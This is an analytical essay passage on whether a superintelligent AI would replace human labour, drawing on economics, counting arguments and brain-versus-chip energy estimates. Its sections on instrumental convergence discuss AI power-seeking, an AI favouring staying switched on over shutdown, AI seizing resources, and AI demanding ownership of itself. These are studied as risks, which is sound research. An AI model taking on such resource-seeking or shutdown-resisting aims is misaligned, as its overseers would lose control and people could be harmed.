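Smith cites a formal model by the economists Korinek and Suh in which wages depend heavily on whether people keep any tasks that machines cannot do. As long as a few remain, machines make human labour more valuable, and wages can rise without limit. Once machines can do the last one, people become poor substitutes for them and wages collapse, though not to zero. By definition, a machine cannot take over a task that customers value because a person does it.

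### Paying for a person

Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, thinks there will be many such tasks. In *What will be scarce?* (2026), he calls them the relational sector, which includes teaching, nursing, therapy, hospitality and handmade goods. Starbucks, for example, tried to run its shops with more automation and fewer workers, decided this had been a mistake, and is now hiring more baristas per shop. Buyers of art care even more about who made it. EIG's *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch* describes a supposed Picasso that sold for $2 million before it was found to be a forgery in 2008. The owner was unhappy even though it was a perfect visual replica.

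Imas and Graelin Mandel tested this preference by having people bid on art prints. When bidders learned that a print was the only copy rather than one of many, human-made art gained 44% in value and AI-generated art gained 21%. Imas infers that people see anything an AI makes as endlessly reproducible. The experiment measured attitudes to art while AI-made art was still new, so it is only weak evidence about nursing or hospitality, or about people who have grown up with AI.

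The larger argument draws on the history of farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs fewer than 2% today. Machines made food cheap, but people could eat only so much, so they spent the savings on other things, and workers moved into factories and then services. Imas cites an estimate by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that more than 75% of such shifts happen because people get richer and want different things, rather than because relative prices change. If AI made manufactured goods and routine services very cheap, spending could shift again, towards the relational sector. The broad categories Imas has in mind already employ nearly 50 million people in the US. But Imas doesn't claim that workers would keep their present share of total income, and expects the argument to fit rich countries better than poor ones.

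Trammell, in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), shows how even a mild taste for human services could have a large effect. Let *K* be the amount of machine-made goods per person and *L* the amount of human services, and suppose that a person's satisfaction is

*u* = 10(1 − e^(−*K*)) + (1 − e^(−*L*)).

Machine goods alone can raise satisfaction to 10, and human services can add at most 1. But the number of people is limited, so the quantity of human services, *L*, stays fixed while the quantity of machine goods, *K*, grows. In a competitive market, prices are proportional to the value of one more unit, which is 10e^(−*K*) for machine goods and e^(−*L*) for human services. If *L* is 1, people spend 9% of their income on human services when *K* is 1, 52% when *K* is 5 and 99% when *K* is 10. By then, more machine goods would add so little satisfaction that people would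 rather have a concert ticket than twice as many of them.

Trammell nevertheless doubts that this will happen, because people keep inventing new things to want. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have used the same formula to predict that singers would eventually earn all the income, once everyone had enough horses, cheese and yurts. But no number of horses could have satisfied the wants that cars and smartphones now satisfy, and after a thousand years of growth, singers still earn a share close to zero. In the US, the whole arts, entertainment and recreation sector makes up 1.1% of the economy, and its wages make up less than 0.6%.

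Trammell represents inventions by replacing the first part of the formula with *N*(1 − e^(−*K*/*N*)), where *N* rises as new goods appear. If *N* always equalled *K*, human services would receive 1/(1 + *K*) of all spending, or 9% when *K* is 10 and 1% when *K* is 100. Yet a unit of human services would still buy one unit of machine goods. People's share of income could therefore fall while their pay held steady, and Trammell thinks wages might even rise.

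Human services also take up customers' time. People already spend far more on films than on live theatre, and sufficiently good machine entertainment could make even a free evening with a human performer unattractive. Imas replies that performers are the wrong example. A doctor might leave all the paperwork and analysis to AI and still be worth paying to deliver the diagnosis in person. Imas told Patel that nobody has good data on how much patients would pay for that.

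This argument applies to human customers. When Patel asked about AIs that made their own decisions, Imas saw no reason to expect them to prefer dealing with people. Demand for human services would then depend on how much money people still had to spend on one another.

### Work that doesn't pay for food

Brian Albrecht, in *You are not a horse* (2026), points out that demand for human labour would reach zero only if no dollar that anyone spent passed through a human hand at any stage of production. But people could starve long before demand fell that far. Before trade, an hour of work in Sylvania produces 1.5 buns. With trade, it produces a hot dog, which buys two buns. If Sylvanians had to eat three buns for every hour they worked, they would still starve even though trade had raised their pay by a third.

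In *On comparative advantage and AGI*, Charles Dillon accepts that the law of comparative advantage almost always applies, and considers it a distraction for that reason. About 20% of people in Africa are undernourished, and 78%, or about a billion people, cannot afford a healthy diet, although they too have a comparative advantage in something. In rich countries, some people with cognitive disabilities could earn only far less than the minimum wage. Dillon argues that everyone would be in that position next to a sufficiently capable AI. The African figures are better evidence about trade than about AI, since many poor farmers suffer from having too few machines. Econlib is more hopeful about jobs, but also concedes that the law doesn't determine how the gains from trade are divided. It cites a model by the economist Restrepo in which wages approach the cost of the compute that could replace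 a worker.

Yudkowsky's more basic objection is that Ricardo's arithmetic assumes everyone's labour will continue to exist. Freedonia can choose whether to trade with Sylvania, but not whether there should be any Sylvanians. Suppose instead that Freedonia could take Sylvania's land and use it to support more Freedonians. They would make Sylvania's 45 hot dogs in 27 hours instead of 45, and Freedonia would keep the 30 buns it used to send in exchange. Yudkowsky's historical example is the European conquest of the Americas. Europeans could have traded with Native Americans and left them their land, but the land may have been worth at least as much to them as the labour of the people living on it.

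Smith and Tabarrok assume that people would own AIs and would have to buy land and energy from whoever held those resources. Smith acknowledges the first assumption, and one of his remaining worries is that AI might one day successfully demand to own itself.

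## The objection that nobody can predict what an AI would find

The replacement view and the economic case for keeping people in work both compare people with machines that somebody has already imagined. Other writers doubt that anyone can forecast so much. Daily Nous' *Thinking about Life with AI* (2023) reports, for instance, that the economist Tyler Cowen stresses our "radical uncertainty" about a future with AI. On this objection, a superintelligence deciding whether to use human workers would choose among solutions that are mostly unknown to us, so anyone who says which one it would prefer is guessing.

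### What we don't know

Nobody can list all the alternatives to human workers that a superintelligence might find. Someone asked in 1800 for the cheapest way to send a message across the Atlantic would have compared ships and would not have thought of a telegraph cable. A superintelligence would be much better at inventing things than we are, so our list is probably missing the best alternatives.

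We also don't know what goal the AI would have, so we don't know what would count as efficient. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines an AI whose only aim is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to gather resources or develop better technology would only delay the milk, and the quickest courier might well be a person already in the shop. An AI that wanted to put the Nike symbol on the face of the moon, another of Gallow's examples, would probably prefer machines to human workers, because machines don't need air.

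New technology could also change the ranking of the options we have listed. Human labour would compare less well if cheap robots could repair themselves, but better if a drug let people work well on three hours' sleep. If energy became nearly free, saving it would hardly matter, and the ranking might depend on land or some rare metal instead.

Finally, the best solution might be neither ordinary people nor machines. In their symmetry example, Yudkowsky and Soares allow for clones and engineered humans. An AI that found neurons useful might grow brain tissue without most of the rest of the body, to save energy. This is a good objection to the claim that *machines* would replace people, but the tissue would replace them just as thoroughly. Existing people would keep their work only if the best solution was to upgrade them.

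### People as one ticket in a lottery

Yudkowsky and Soares start from the same large solution space and draw the opposite conclusion. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say people tend to invent stories in which an AI does what humans want and ignore the many more scenarios in which it does "one of a million other things". This is a counting argument, which *Counting arguments in AI safety* describes in general form: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, and we have no strong reason to expect a Y, we should expect an X.

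Yudkowsky gives a version with money in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. If the billionaire Bernard Arnault spent $170 billion at random, $77 at a time, he would run out after about 2.2 billion purchases. There are far more than 2.2 billion things to do with $77, so he would be very unlikely to do any particular one.

Suppose that people are one of *N* + 1 possible solutions to some problem, and that we know nothing else about any of them. Each is then equally likely to be the best, so people have a chance of 1/(*N* + 1). With nine alternatives that is 10%, and with 999,999 it is one in a million. Any particular robot has the same chance, so the objectors are right that we can't say which solution is best. The same assumption also lets us be nearly certain that people aren't the best if there are many alternatives, just as someone with one of a million lottery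 tickets can expect to lose without knowing who will win.

So our ignorance of what an AI would find is no reason to think people would be safe. If anything, complete ignorance would support Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. The better response is that we do know some things, and they make people quite unlike a random lottery ticket.

### Why the tickets aren't alike

The calculation works only if the options are exchangeable, meaning we would have no reason to bet differently if someone swapped their labels. People aren't exchangeable with a random arrangement of matter, because they can already translate reports and repair roofs, while almost every other arrangement of 70 kilograms of atoms can do neither.

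In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares counting arguments about AI to a creationist argument about biology. Creationists count the possible sequences of a protein's building blocks, point out that hardly any work, and conclude that working proteins could not have arisen without a designer. But natural selection builds on sequences that already work rather than drawing them at random. The comparison is a good reason not to treat an AI's choice as a random draw. But it doesn't show that people would be the most efficient producers, because a deliberate search can also find a rare option that is more efficient.

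The count also depends on how finely we divide the options. Thorstad shows this in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), using a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues about AIs and shutdown. In their model, shutdown is a single state, while staying switched on leads to many, so most ways of assigning values to the states favour staying on. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states where the AI only counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same reasoning implies that most AIs would go there.

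If an AI were equally likely to choose each available state, we could easily make it safe by adding many states in which it counts sheep. If it instead saw that those states are much the same, as a sensible agent would, we could infer little from their number about what it would do. The same problem arises when "keep people" is counted as one option against a million machine designs. There are also at least a million ways to organize a human workforce, and counting each one separately would raise people's chance from one in a million to about a half.

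Neither count is much use without some idea of how much the options differ. If a million human workforces would all perform about equally well, the chance that one of them is the best option is little better than if there were only one. Machine designs probably vary far more, since people all have the same kind of body and brain. That variety is a better reason than the number of designs to expect the best option to be a machine.

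Evolution gives people a head start on some tasks. Suppose natural selection has in effect tried *k* designs and kept the best, and an AI then tries *N* more from the same pool. Each of the *N* + *k* designs is equally likely to be the best, so the existing design remains the best with probability *k*/(*N* + *k*). If *k* and *N* are both 1,000, that probability is 50%. If the AI tries a million designs instead, the probability falls to 0.1%.

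The size of *k* depends on the task. Natural selection has worked for a very long time on walking over rough ground and digesting plants, but not on reading contracts. Engineers can take a long time to match its results, as the slow progress of synthetic meat shows. But natural selection was limited to designs that grow from living cells, and it favoured animals that left more descendants, not those that did the most work for their food. An AI could choose from a different and perhaps better set of designs.

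Searching also uses resources. Suppose solutions score anywhere from 0 to 1 with equal probability, and people score 0.9. A new solution then has a 10% chance of being better, by 0.05 on average, so the expected gain from trying one more is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. If each trial used resources worth more than that, the AI should keep using people, even though a tenth of all possible solutions would beat them.

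Gallow makes a related point, that a larger menu of options takes more thought to search. A superintelligence might find this thinking easy, but Gallow is wary of assuming that it would matter little, since whether it is a drawback depends on what the AI wants, which we don't know. That seems too cautious for an AI with any large project, because the resources it used for searching would be unavailable for the project. But such an AI would also gain more from a good solution, since it could search once and use the result a million times. The effort of searching would thus mainly protect people in small or urgent jobs, such as fetching milk.

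The resources needed to switch matter in much the same way. Suppose people do a job for 100 units of resources a year, and machines could do it for 90 but would take 200 to build. The machines would save 10 units a year, so it would take 20 years to recover the resources used to build them. An AI that discounted the future by 5% a year would value that saving at 200 and have no reason to prefer either option, while a more patient AI would switch. The resources needed to switch could therefore delay replacement for a long time, but they are a weak reason to expect people to keep their jobs forever.

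### Predicting the result but not the method

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge once tried to write something like a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it, writing, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that writers cannot extrapolate past the creation of minds greater than their own.

Yudkowsky uses the term Vingean uncertainty for our position when we try to predict a smarter agent. The article *Vingean uncertainty* grants that we can't predict exactly what such an agent will do. If you could predict every move of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves yourself. But the article argues that we can still know some things about the agent. Deep Blue's programmers didn't know its next move, but they knew it would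 try to win. According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, the stronger we think a chess program is, the surer we become of the game's result and the less sure of the program's next move.

To see why this isn't a contradiction, suppose that Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and you give each a 5% chance. Now imagine a second program, RandomBlue, which picks its moves at random using your percentages. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, yet you should expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If RandomBlue makes a move that looks terrible, it probably is terrible, but if Deep Blue makes one, you have probably missed something.

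We can predict some things about a superintelligence. If it wanted to build something, we could reasonably expect it to succeed by some method we hadn't thought of, just as we can be sure that a chess program will win without knowing whether it will still have both its knights on move 30. Whether a superintelligence would use human workers is harder to predict, because that is part of the method.

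Yudkowsky thinks we can predict something about methods. In *The Sun is big*, he says that the chess program Stockfish fights for every pawn unless it is luring you into a worse trap. By analogy, a superintelligence wouldn't spend resources on people without getting something back. But the analogy can't settle whether it would get something back, which is the point in dispute.

We know that a chess program tries to checkmate the other king and that the rules won't change during the game, but we may know neither the goal of a superintelligence nor the technology it would have. We can then safely predict that it will achieve its goal, but that prediction isn't very informative, because the goal might or might not involve people.

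*Vingean uncertainty* mentions an exception for domains so simple and closed that we may already know the best possible play. No superintelligence could beat a careful adult at noughts and crosses. Physical limits allow similar predictions. We can rule out the plan in *The Matrix*, for example, without knowing what the machines would build instead.

### One better option is enough

If an AI can find any solution that beats people and is available in sufficient quantity, people lose the job, so the replacement view doesn't require anyone to identify the best solution. The chance of finding one can be high even when each alternative is unlikely to beat people. If each alternative has probability *p* of beating people, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *N* does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. When *p* is 0.1%, that chance is 63% with a thousand alternatives and 99.995% with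 ten thousand.

This argument is stronger than the lottery argument because it doesn't treat people as a random draw. People can be better than 99.9% of the alternatives and still very probably lose to one of the rest. But the result relies heavily on the alternatives succeeding or failing independently. Ten thousand designs for a robot hand might all fail for the same reason, such as the lack of a material that is soft, strong and able to heal. If there were a 30% chance that one obstacle blocked every alternative, no number of designs could raise the chance of replacement above 70%.

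The argument also depends on what counts as better. As with the translator, a slower and more expensive worker can be the right choice when the machine has more valuable work to do. And where customers are paying for a person's attention, as Imas expects many to do, a machine doesn't provide the same service, however good it is. The argument is strongest for goods that nobody minds buying from a machine, if the AI can build the machines that make them as fast as it finds uses for those machines.

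### What follows from unknown desires

An AI's methods may be predictable even if its goal is unknown. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that many different goals would lead an intelligent agent to pursue the same things, including survival, resources and better technology. He calls this instrumental convergence. If he is right, an AI might look for more efficient producers than people, whatever it wanted to produce.

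Gallow tested the thesis by imagining a superintelligence called Sia whose desires are unknown. Gallow assigns each possible history of the world a number for how well it would satisfy Sia's desires, and treats these numbers as independent random draws. The average is the same for every history, and each number is as likely to fall a given distance above it as below it. Sia then chooses whatever it expects to satisfy its desires best.

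Sia is equally likely to prefer either of two acts. If the acts are "keep people as producers" and "replace them", each has a 50% chance of being preferred. With more than two acts the chances can differ, but none falls below 1/2^(*n*−1), where *n* is the number of acts. This minimum is 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four, but it shrinks quickly and is less than one in a million for 21.

Gallow does find three biases. First, Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. The value of an act with many possible outcomes is an average over those outcomes, so it is seldom very high or very low. An act with one certain outcome is more often the worst option, but also more often the best, and Sia picks the best. In Gallow's illustration with three acts, Sia has about a 38% chance of choosing the one that leaves the least to chance, 33% for the next and 29% for the one that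 leaves the most.

Sia also tends to favour acts that allow more choices later. Suppose it sees ten prizes, one a day, and may take only one. The first prize has a one in ten chance of being its favourite, so it will wait 90% of the time. (This is the lottery again, and here it works, because we really do know nothing that distinguishes the prizes.)

The remaining bias is towards the AI keeping its present desires, since with new desires it would probably stop pursuing the old ones. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute even this in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that an agent can be rational about means and ends without preserving its goals.

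None of these biases clearly favours getting rid of people. A world without people might be more predictable, but removing them might be very unpredictable, since they would respond. Replacing people might give Sia more choices, such as which machines to build. But Gallow points out that other agents tend to force Sia to make decisions, so it might face fewer choices in a world without people. A bias towards more choices also need not make Sia cautious. Suppose it could either stop now and certainly survive, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again each time it lived. It would be more likely to start by playing than to stop.

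An act can also remain very unlikely even when a bias favors it. People asked to pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but hardly anyone will say either.

### Replies to Gallow

The most useful criticism comes from a commenter on Gallow's draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, who points out that the 50% result compares whole plans, whereas instrumental convergence is about how plans begin. Any two particular plans might be equally likely to suit Sia, even if nearly all of the best plans started with "improve technology".

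For example, suppose you have ten turns to reach some point on a straight road 90 miles long. You can walk up to one mile a turn, or spend the first turn fetching a bicycle and then ride up to ten miles a turn. You can reach only the first 10 miles on foot, but the whole road by bicycle. If every destination is equally likely, there is an eight-in-nine chance that you need the bicycle. So someone who can't predict your destination can still predict that you will probably fetch the bicycle.

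Gallow replied that such cases involve two opposing biases. More plans begin with the technology, but those plans may also leave more to chance, and Gallow had "no idea" which bias would be stronger. The bicycle example involves no uncertainty about how bicycles work, so the reply doesn't help there. The reply is stronger for real technology, which can surprise its inventors.

Other commenters questioned the assumption that Sia's desires about different histories are unconnected. On that assumption, we could know that Sia loves a world with a billion paperclips and still have no idea whether it would like one with a billion and one. Hardly any goals work like that. An AI that wanted paperclips would generally like more of them, and would have a use for more steel. Gallow answers that critics should say which probabilities they would use instead. That is a fair demand, but it applies to Gallow's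 own choice too, since treating desires as unconnected is also an assumption about what AIs are like.

Tarsney (2025) avoids this assumption in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, which defines power as the range of outcomes, and of probabilities for them, that an agent can bring about. An agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose a position that offers everything another does and more. If the position extends the agent's abilities in every direction, as extra money, energy or computing power might, practically every such agent will choose it. An earlier model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares also supported the idea that agents with different goals would gather resources, but Tarsney notes that it made specific assumptions about how the world divides into regions and how resources grow there.

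Tarsney also proves that this method cannot rank every pair of positions. For example, an agent might compare two positions with the same four possible outcomes. In the first, it can rule out any one outcome and leave the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to one-half and leave the others at one-sixth each. An agent that wants only to avoid one disaster will prefer the first position, because there it can rule the disaster out. An agent that cares about only one outcome will prefer the second, because there it can give that outcome a probability of one-half instead of one-third. Nobody can say which position is more attractive without knowing something about the agent's goals.

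The gaps in Tarsney's ranking matter less when an agent could get close to absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost anything with near certainty. An agent with nearly any goal would find such power attractive unless it already had good prospects or would lose a lot by trying to get it. An AI with many rivals would face more of the trade-offs that the ranking can't settle.

Tarsney's result implies that supporting human workers would have a real downside for an AI with almost any goal, because the energy and materials would be useful for something else. The result doesn't establish whether people's work would be worth more than the resources used to support them. An agent can also want power without having to take it from others. In Tarsney's example, friends who order a pizza together could each have complete control over the toppings if all of them were happy to accept any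 suggestion. Agents that want different things and won't compromise are more likely to have to compete.

Thorstad objects to treating the goals as random. Someone deciding whether to help an old lady across the street could also rob, blackmail or murder her, but having more bad options than good ones doesn't make a decent person more likely to choose a bad one. Similarly, an AI's training should make some goals much more likely than others. That is a good reason not to judge how likely a goal is by counting the possible ones. But we can't tell from the objection from ignorance whether training would reliably produce an AI that cared about people.

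### Uncertainty in both directions

If nobody can predict what an AI would find, nobody can be sure that it would find people useful. Scott Alexander criticizes Cowen on roughly these grounds in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to conclude that a situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain.

The case for keeping people in work faces the same doubts as the case for replacing them. Smith's argument depends on compute staying scarce relative to its uses, and an unknown technology could make it abundant. Imas's argument depends on customers continuing to want human service, although nobody knows what machines will be able to offer them. An AI with strange goals might not want anything that people could sell. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares present no theory that data could falsify, but a promise that human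 work will keep its value after every future invention would be just as hard to test.

The objection is weakest against claims that hold whatever anyone invents, such as the limits on the efficiency of heat engines. It also doesn't affect measurements of existing brains, bodies and machines, as long as nobody mistakes today's machines for the best a superintelligence could build.

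## Thinking: the energy cost of brains and computers

A brain runs on about 20 watts, while a single leading AI chip draws more than 1,000. This gap seems to count against premise 3 of the replacement view, which says machines could do mental work with fewer resources than people. But brains and chips may do different amounts of thinking per watt. To compare them, researchers either estimate how much computing would match a brain, or give people and AI the same task and measure what each uses.

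### How much computing matches a brain

The usual unit of computation is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Joe Carlsmith's 2020 report *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* estimated how many FLOPs per second a computer would need to do tasks as well as a brain does. One of its methods counts synapses, the junctions where brain cells pass signals to each other. A brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each passes on between 0.1 and 1 signals per second. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOPs to reproduce what a synapse does with each signal. Multiplying these figures gives a range from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOPs per second.

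Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 operations per second is more likely than not to be enough, and that there is less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10^21. Both figures assume that the right software exists, and writing it may be the hard part. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, the AI researcher Jacob Cannell, who also wrote *Brain Efficiency*, estimates that the brain performs 10^23 to 10^25 operations over 30 years. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so this comes to 10^14 to 10^16 operations per second, which fits Carlsmith's range.

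Dividing the required operations per second by a chip's operations per joule gives the power a machine would need. Nvidia's B300, one of the leading chips of 2026, can do about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers while drawing 1,400 watts, or about 1.8 × 10^12 operations per joule.

| Operations per second to match a brain | Power needed on B300 chips | Compared with the brain's 20 watts |
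|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 5.6 watts | about a quarter |
| 10^15 | 560 watts | 28 times |
| 10^17 | 56 kilowatts | 2,800 times |
| 10^21 | 560 megawatts | 28 million times |

Present chips may already be more energy-efficient than the brain, or they may be millions of times less efficient. The middle estimate is that they are 28 times less efficient.

These figures understate the power a chip needs in practice, because they leave out cooling, networking and the rest of the building. Epoch AI describes a data centre with 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, each of which does about 10^15 16-bit operations per second. That is 1.6 kilowatts for each H100's worth of computing. On the middle estimate of the brain's computing power, matching one brain would therefore take as much power as 80 brains use. Newer sites should need less power for the same amount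 of computing.

Chips also rarely reach their top speed, often because they are waiting for data. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, argues for measuring memory and the links between chips as well as operations per second. Cannell thinks a brain needs about as many bytes of memory traffic as operations, and a B300 can read only about 8 × 10^12 bytes per second. On the middle estimate, one artificial brain would then need 125 chips just to fetch data, and they would draw 175 kilowatts. Data centres partly avoid this problem by running many copies of a model together, so that one read from memory can serve all of them.

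Machines do better when compared with a whole worker. The body uses 100 watts around the clock, which comes to 438 watt-hours per hour worked when spread over 2,000 working hours a year. A machine that thought at human speed could therefore draw 438 watts and match the worker's energy use. The B300's 560 watts is already close to that. The table doesn't show whether anyone has software that can get a brain's worth of thinking out of those operations.

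### Landauer's limit

Chips have become far more efficient over the decades, and physics gives some idea of how much further they could go. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least

*E* = *kT* ln 2

of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin) and *T* is the temperature in kelvin. Erasing a bit means setting it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before, so two possible states become one. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't let possibilities vanish like that. The surroundings have to take them up as disorder, which means heat.

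At body temperature (310 kelvin), the limit is 3 × 10^−21 joules per bit erased. A brain running on 20 watts can therefore erase at most 6.7 × 10^21 bits per second. If each of the brain's operations erases at least one bit, this is another ceiling on its computing power, not far above Carlsmith's 10^21.

Cooling a computer lowers *T* but doesn't get total energy use below the limit, because even a perfect refrigerator would use all the energy saved to pump the heat out into a warm room. A reversible computer might avoid the limit, because it wouldn't erase anything and Landauer's formula would therefore set no minimum for its operations. Nobody has built a practical one, and it would probably have to run slowly.

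A B300 uses 5.6 × 10^−13 joules per operation, nearly 200 million times the limit for one bit, *kT* ln 2. That ratio overstates how much chips could improve, because multiplying two numbers involves many bits and a switch that used only *kT* ln 2 would keep flipping by accident. Cutting accidental flips to one in 10^15 takes roughly 50 times as much energy.

### How close the brain is to the limit

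In a 2021 passage that Cannell quotes, Yudkowsky estimated that a brain uses roughly 500,000 times as much energy to compute as thermodynamics requires. Yudkowsky argued that a nerve cell has to pump thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of its fibres before it can fire again, which looks like a wasteful way to send a signal, and concluded that it must be possible in principle to build an AGI that computes much more efficiently than a brain.

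Cannell replies that this is the wrong comparison, because a synapse multiplies an incoming signal by the strength of the connection and adds the result to a running total, which takes orders of magnitude more energy than flipping one bit. Signals also have to travel between brain cells, and Cannell thinks Yudkowsky has no good model of the energy this requires. On this view, the brain is close to the best that any conventional, irreversible computer could do. Cannell's other evidence is that chipmakers are nearing the limit of how far they can shrink circuits, yet the brain is still more energy-efficient. If the brain were a million times worse than the physical limit, computers should have overtaken it long before Moore's law began to slow.

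Much of this dispute depends on how many operations per second the brain performs, which nobody knows and for which Carlsmith gives a wide range. At 10^15 operations per second, the brain uses 2 × 10^−14 joules per operation, enough for about 130,000 reliable bit erasures. An ordinary digital circuit can multiply two 8-bit numbers with a few hundred logic gates. The brain would then use hundreds of times the minimum energy for the arithmetic, and Cannell would have to explain most of the gap by the energy needed to move signals around. At 10^17 operations per second, the energy per operation is enough for only about 1,300 erasures, and the brain looks nearly as efficient as Cannell says.

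Cannell's point about chipmakers is good evidence that the brain will be hard to beat with present manufacturing methods. It is weaker evidence about physical limits, because chips and brains are built very differently and progress in chips could stall for reasons that don't apply to brains. Cannell expects that closing the gap will require neuromorphic chips, which imitate the brain's layout.

The replacement view could hold whether or not Cannell is right. Even if no machine ever thinks on less than 20 watts, one that matched the brain would still have its 22-fold energy advantage over a whole worker. Cannell's argument is stronger against its main target, the idea that an AI could quickly make itself vastly smarter on the hardware it already had.

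### Using more power

An AI could use more energy than a brain does. In the comments on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, habryka objected that a superintelligence could "just make a brain the size of a factory". Another reader recalled a comparison with flight: birds may use fewer calories per mile than jets, but jets go faster and carry passengers. Cannell accepts that energy wouldn't tightly limit an early AGI, but thinks it would limit a superintelligence, which would need far more computing.

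AI computers have grown to the size of factories since Cannell wrote in 2023, when the largest systems used tens of thousands of chips. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, now has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. That is about 1.5 × 10^21 operations per second, enough for 1.5 million brains on Carlsmith's middle estimate. Even if a brain needed 10^21 operations per second, the site could do the arithmetic for one brain.

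Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, made the same point by comparing electricity costs with wages. If a human-level machine used 1,000 times as much power as a brain, or 20 kilowatts, its electricity would cost $2 an hour at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. That is well below the $14.25 minimum wage in Massachusetts, where Byrnes lived.

The calculation is right, but it covers only electricity. The 1.1-gigawatt data centre that Epoch AI describes cost about $35 billion, or $50,000 for each H100's worth of computing. Spread over five years of constant use, that is $1.14 an hour, compared with 16 cents for power. Byrnes's 20-kilowatt machine would need about 13 of these units, so hardware would add $14.50 an hour to the electricity bill, for a total of $16.50. A person on the minimum wage would then be slightly cheaper. At the middle estimate of one H100 per brain, the machine would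 cost $1.30 an hour, far less than the person.

### A failed energy argument against superintelligence

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, argued that energy would stop a superintelligence from being built at all with current kinds of computer. They multiplied four numbers:

*E*(ASI) = *E*(brain) × *f* × *G* × *s*

*E*(brain) is the brain's power, which they took to be 12 watts. The factor *f* is how much more energy computers need than brains for the same computation, *G* is the number of people the AI has to match together, and *s* is how far it has to surpass them. They set *s* at 3 because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's.

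The result depends almost entirely on *f*. The estimate of *f* comes from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in biological detail. Simulating 10 million neurons took 270 kilowatts, which scales up to 2.7 gigawatts for a human brain. The simulation also ran about 30,000 times slower than a real brain, and multiplying by that as well gave an *f* of 2.7 × 10^13. With that value, a superintelligence that had to surpass one person would need 9.7 × 10^14 watts, about 800 times the generating capacity of the US. One that had to surpass all 8 billion people would need 7.8 × 10^24 watts.

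Dividing 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts gives about 2.3 × 10^8, not the published 9 × 10^8. Correcting this error makes every result four times smaller, which wouldn't be enough to make a superintelligence feasible.

The bigger mistake is using the simulation to estimate how much energy an AI would need. Blue Brain was trying to reproduce the biology of neurons, not to do anything useful with them. Similarly, simulating every atom of a pocket calculator on a supercomputer would take far more energy than the calculator itself uses to add. Stiefel and Coggan anticipated this objection. They agreed that an AI needn't copy the brain's structure, but argued that it would have to carry out the same amount of computation, and allowed only a thousandfold saving for leaving out biological detail.

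AI has since made that hard to believe. On their corrected figures, one human-level mind would need 81 trillion watts, about four times as much power as humanity uses in total. Even a thousandth of that would be 81 gigawatts, while whole data centres that serve frontier models to many users draw about one gigawatt. These models are not yet complete substitutes for people. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test in which six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, tried real tasks from Epoch's own work and none met its standard for an employee. But they do too much of a professional's work on too little power for the equation to be a useful guide. The equation was always presented with the caveat that it might not apply to a different kind of computer, but even the chips of the time turned out to be capable of much more than it implied.

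### People and AI on the same task

Comparing energy use on actual tasks avoids having to guess how much computation a synapse does. An ordinary chatbot answer uses about a third of a watt-hour. *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre* (Adolf, 2026) collects three similar figures: 0.34 watt-hours from OpenAI for an average ChatGPT query, 0.24 from Google for its median Gemini text prompt, and about 0.3 from Epoch AI for a typical GPT-4o query. A brain uses 0.34 watt-hours in a minute, and a whole body uses it in 12 seconds. So if a question would take you more than a minute to answer, the chatbot probably uses less energy than your brain alone would.

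In the best-known comparison, *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI than for humans* (2024), Tomlinson and colleagues found that AI emitted 130 to 1,500 times less carbon dioxide than a person when writing a page of text, and 310 to 2,900 times less when making an illustration. They calculated the writer's emissions by multiplying the average hourly emissions of a person in the US or India by the time spent writing, at about 300 words an hour. For the AI, they counted emissions from the electricity used for each query, plus a share of the emissions from training.

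Tomlinson and colleagues measured how much of the world's emissions a writer's time accounts for, which is not the same as how much AI would save. If AI writes a page and saves a writer 50 minutes, the writer's home is still heated during that time, and they may spend it driving.

For a page of text, though, the AI uses less energy than a person wherever we draw the boundary. The chatbot uses 0.34 watt-hours, while in 50 minutes a writer's brain uses 17, the whole body uses 83, and the average American's way of life uses about 7,200. Checking the page could change this result. If an editor spent ten minutes on it, the editor's body would use 17 watt-hours, about 50 times as much as the chatbot did.

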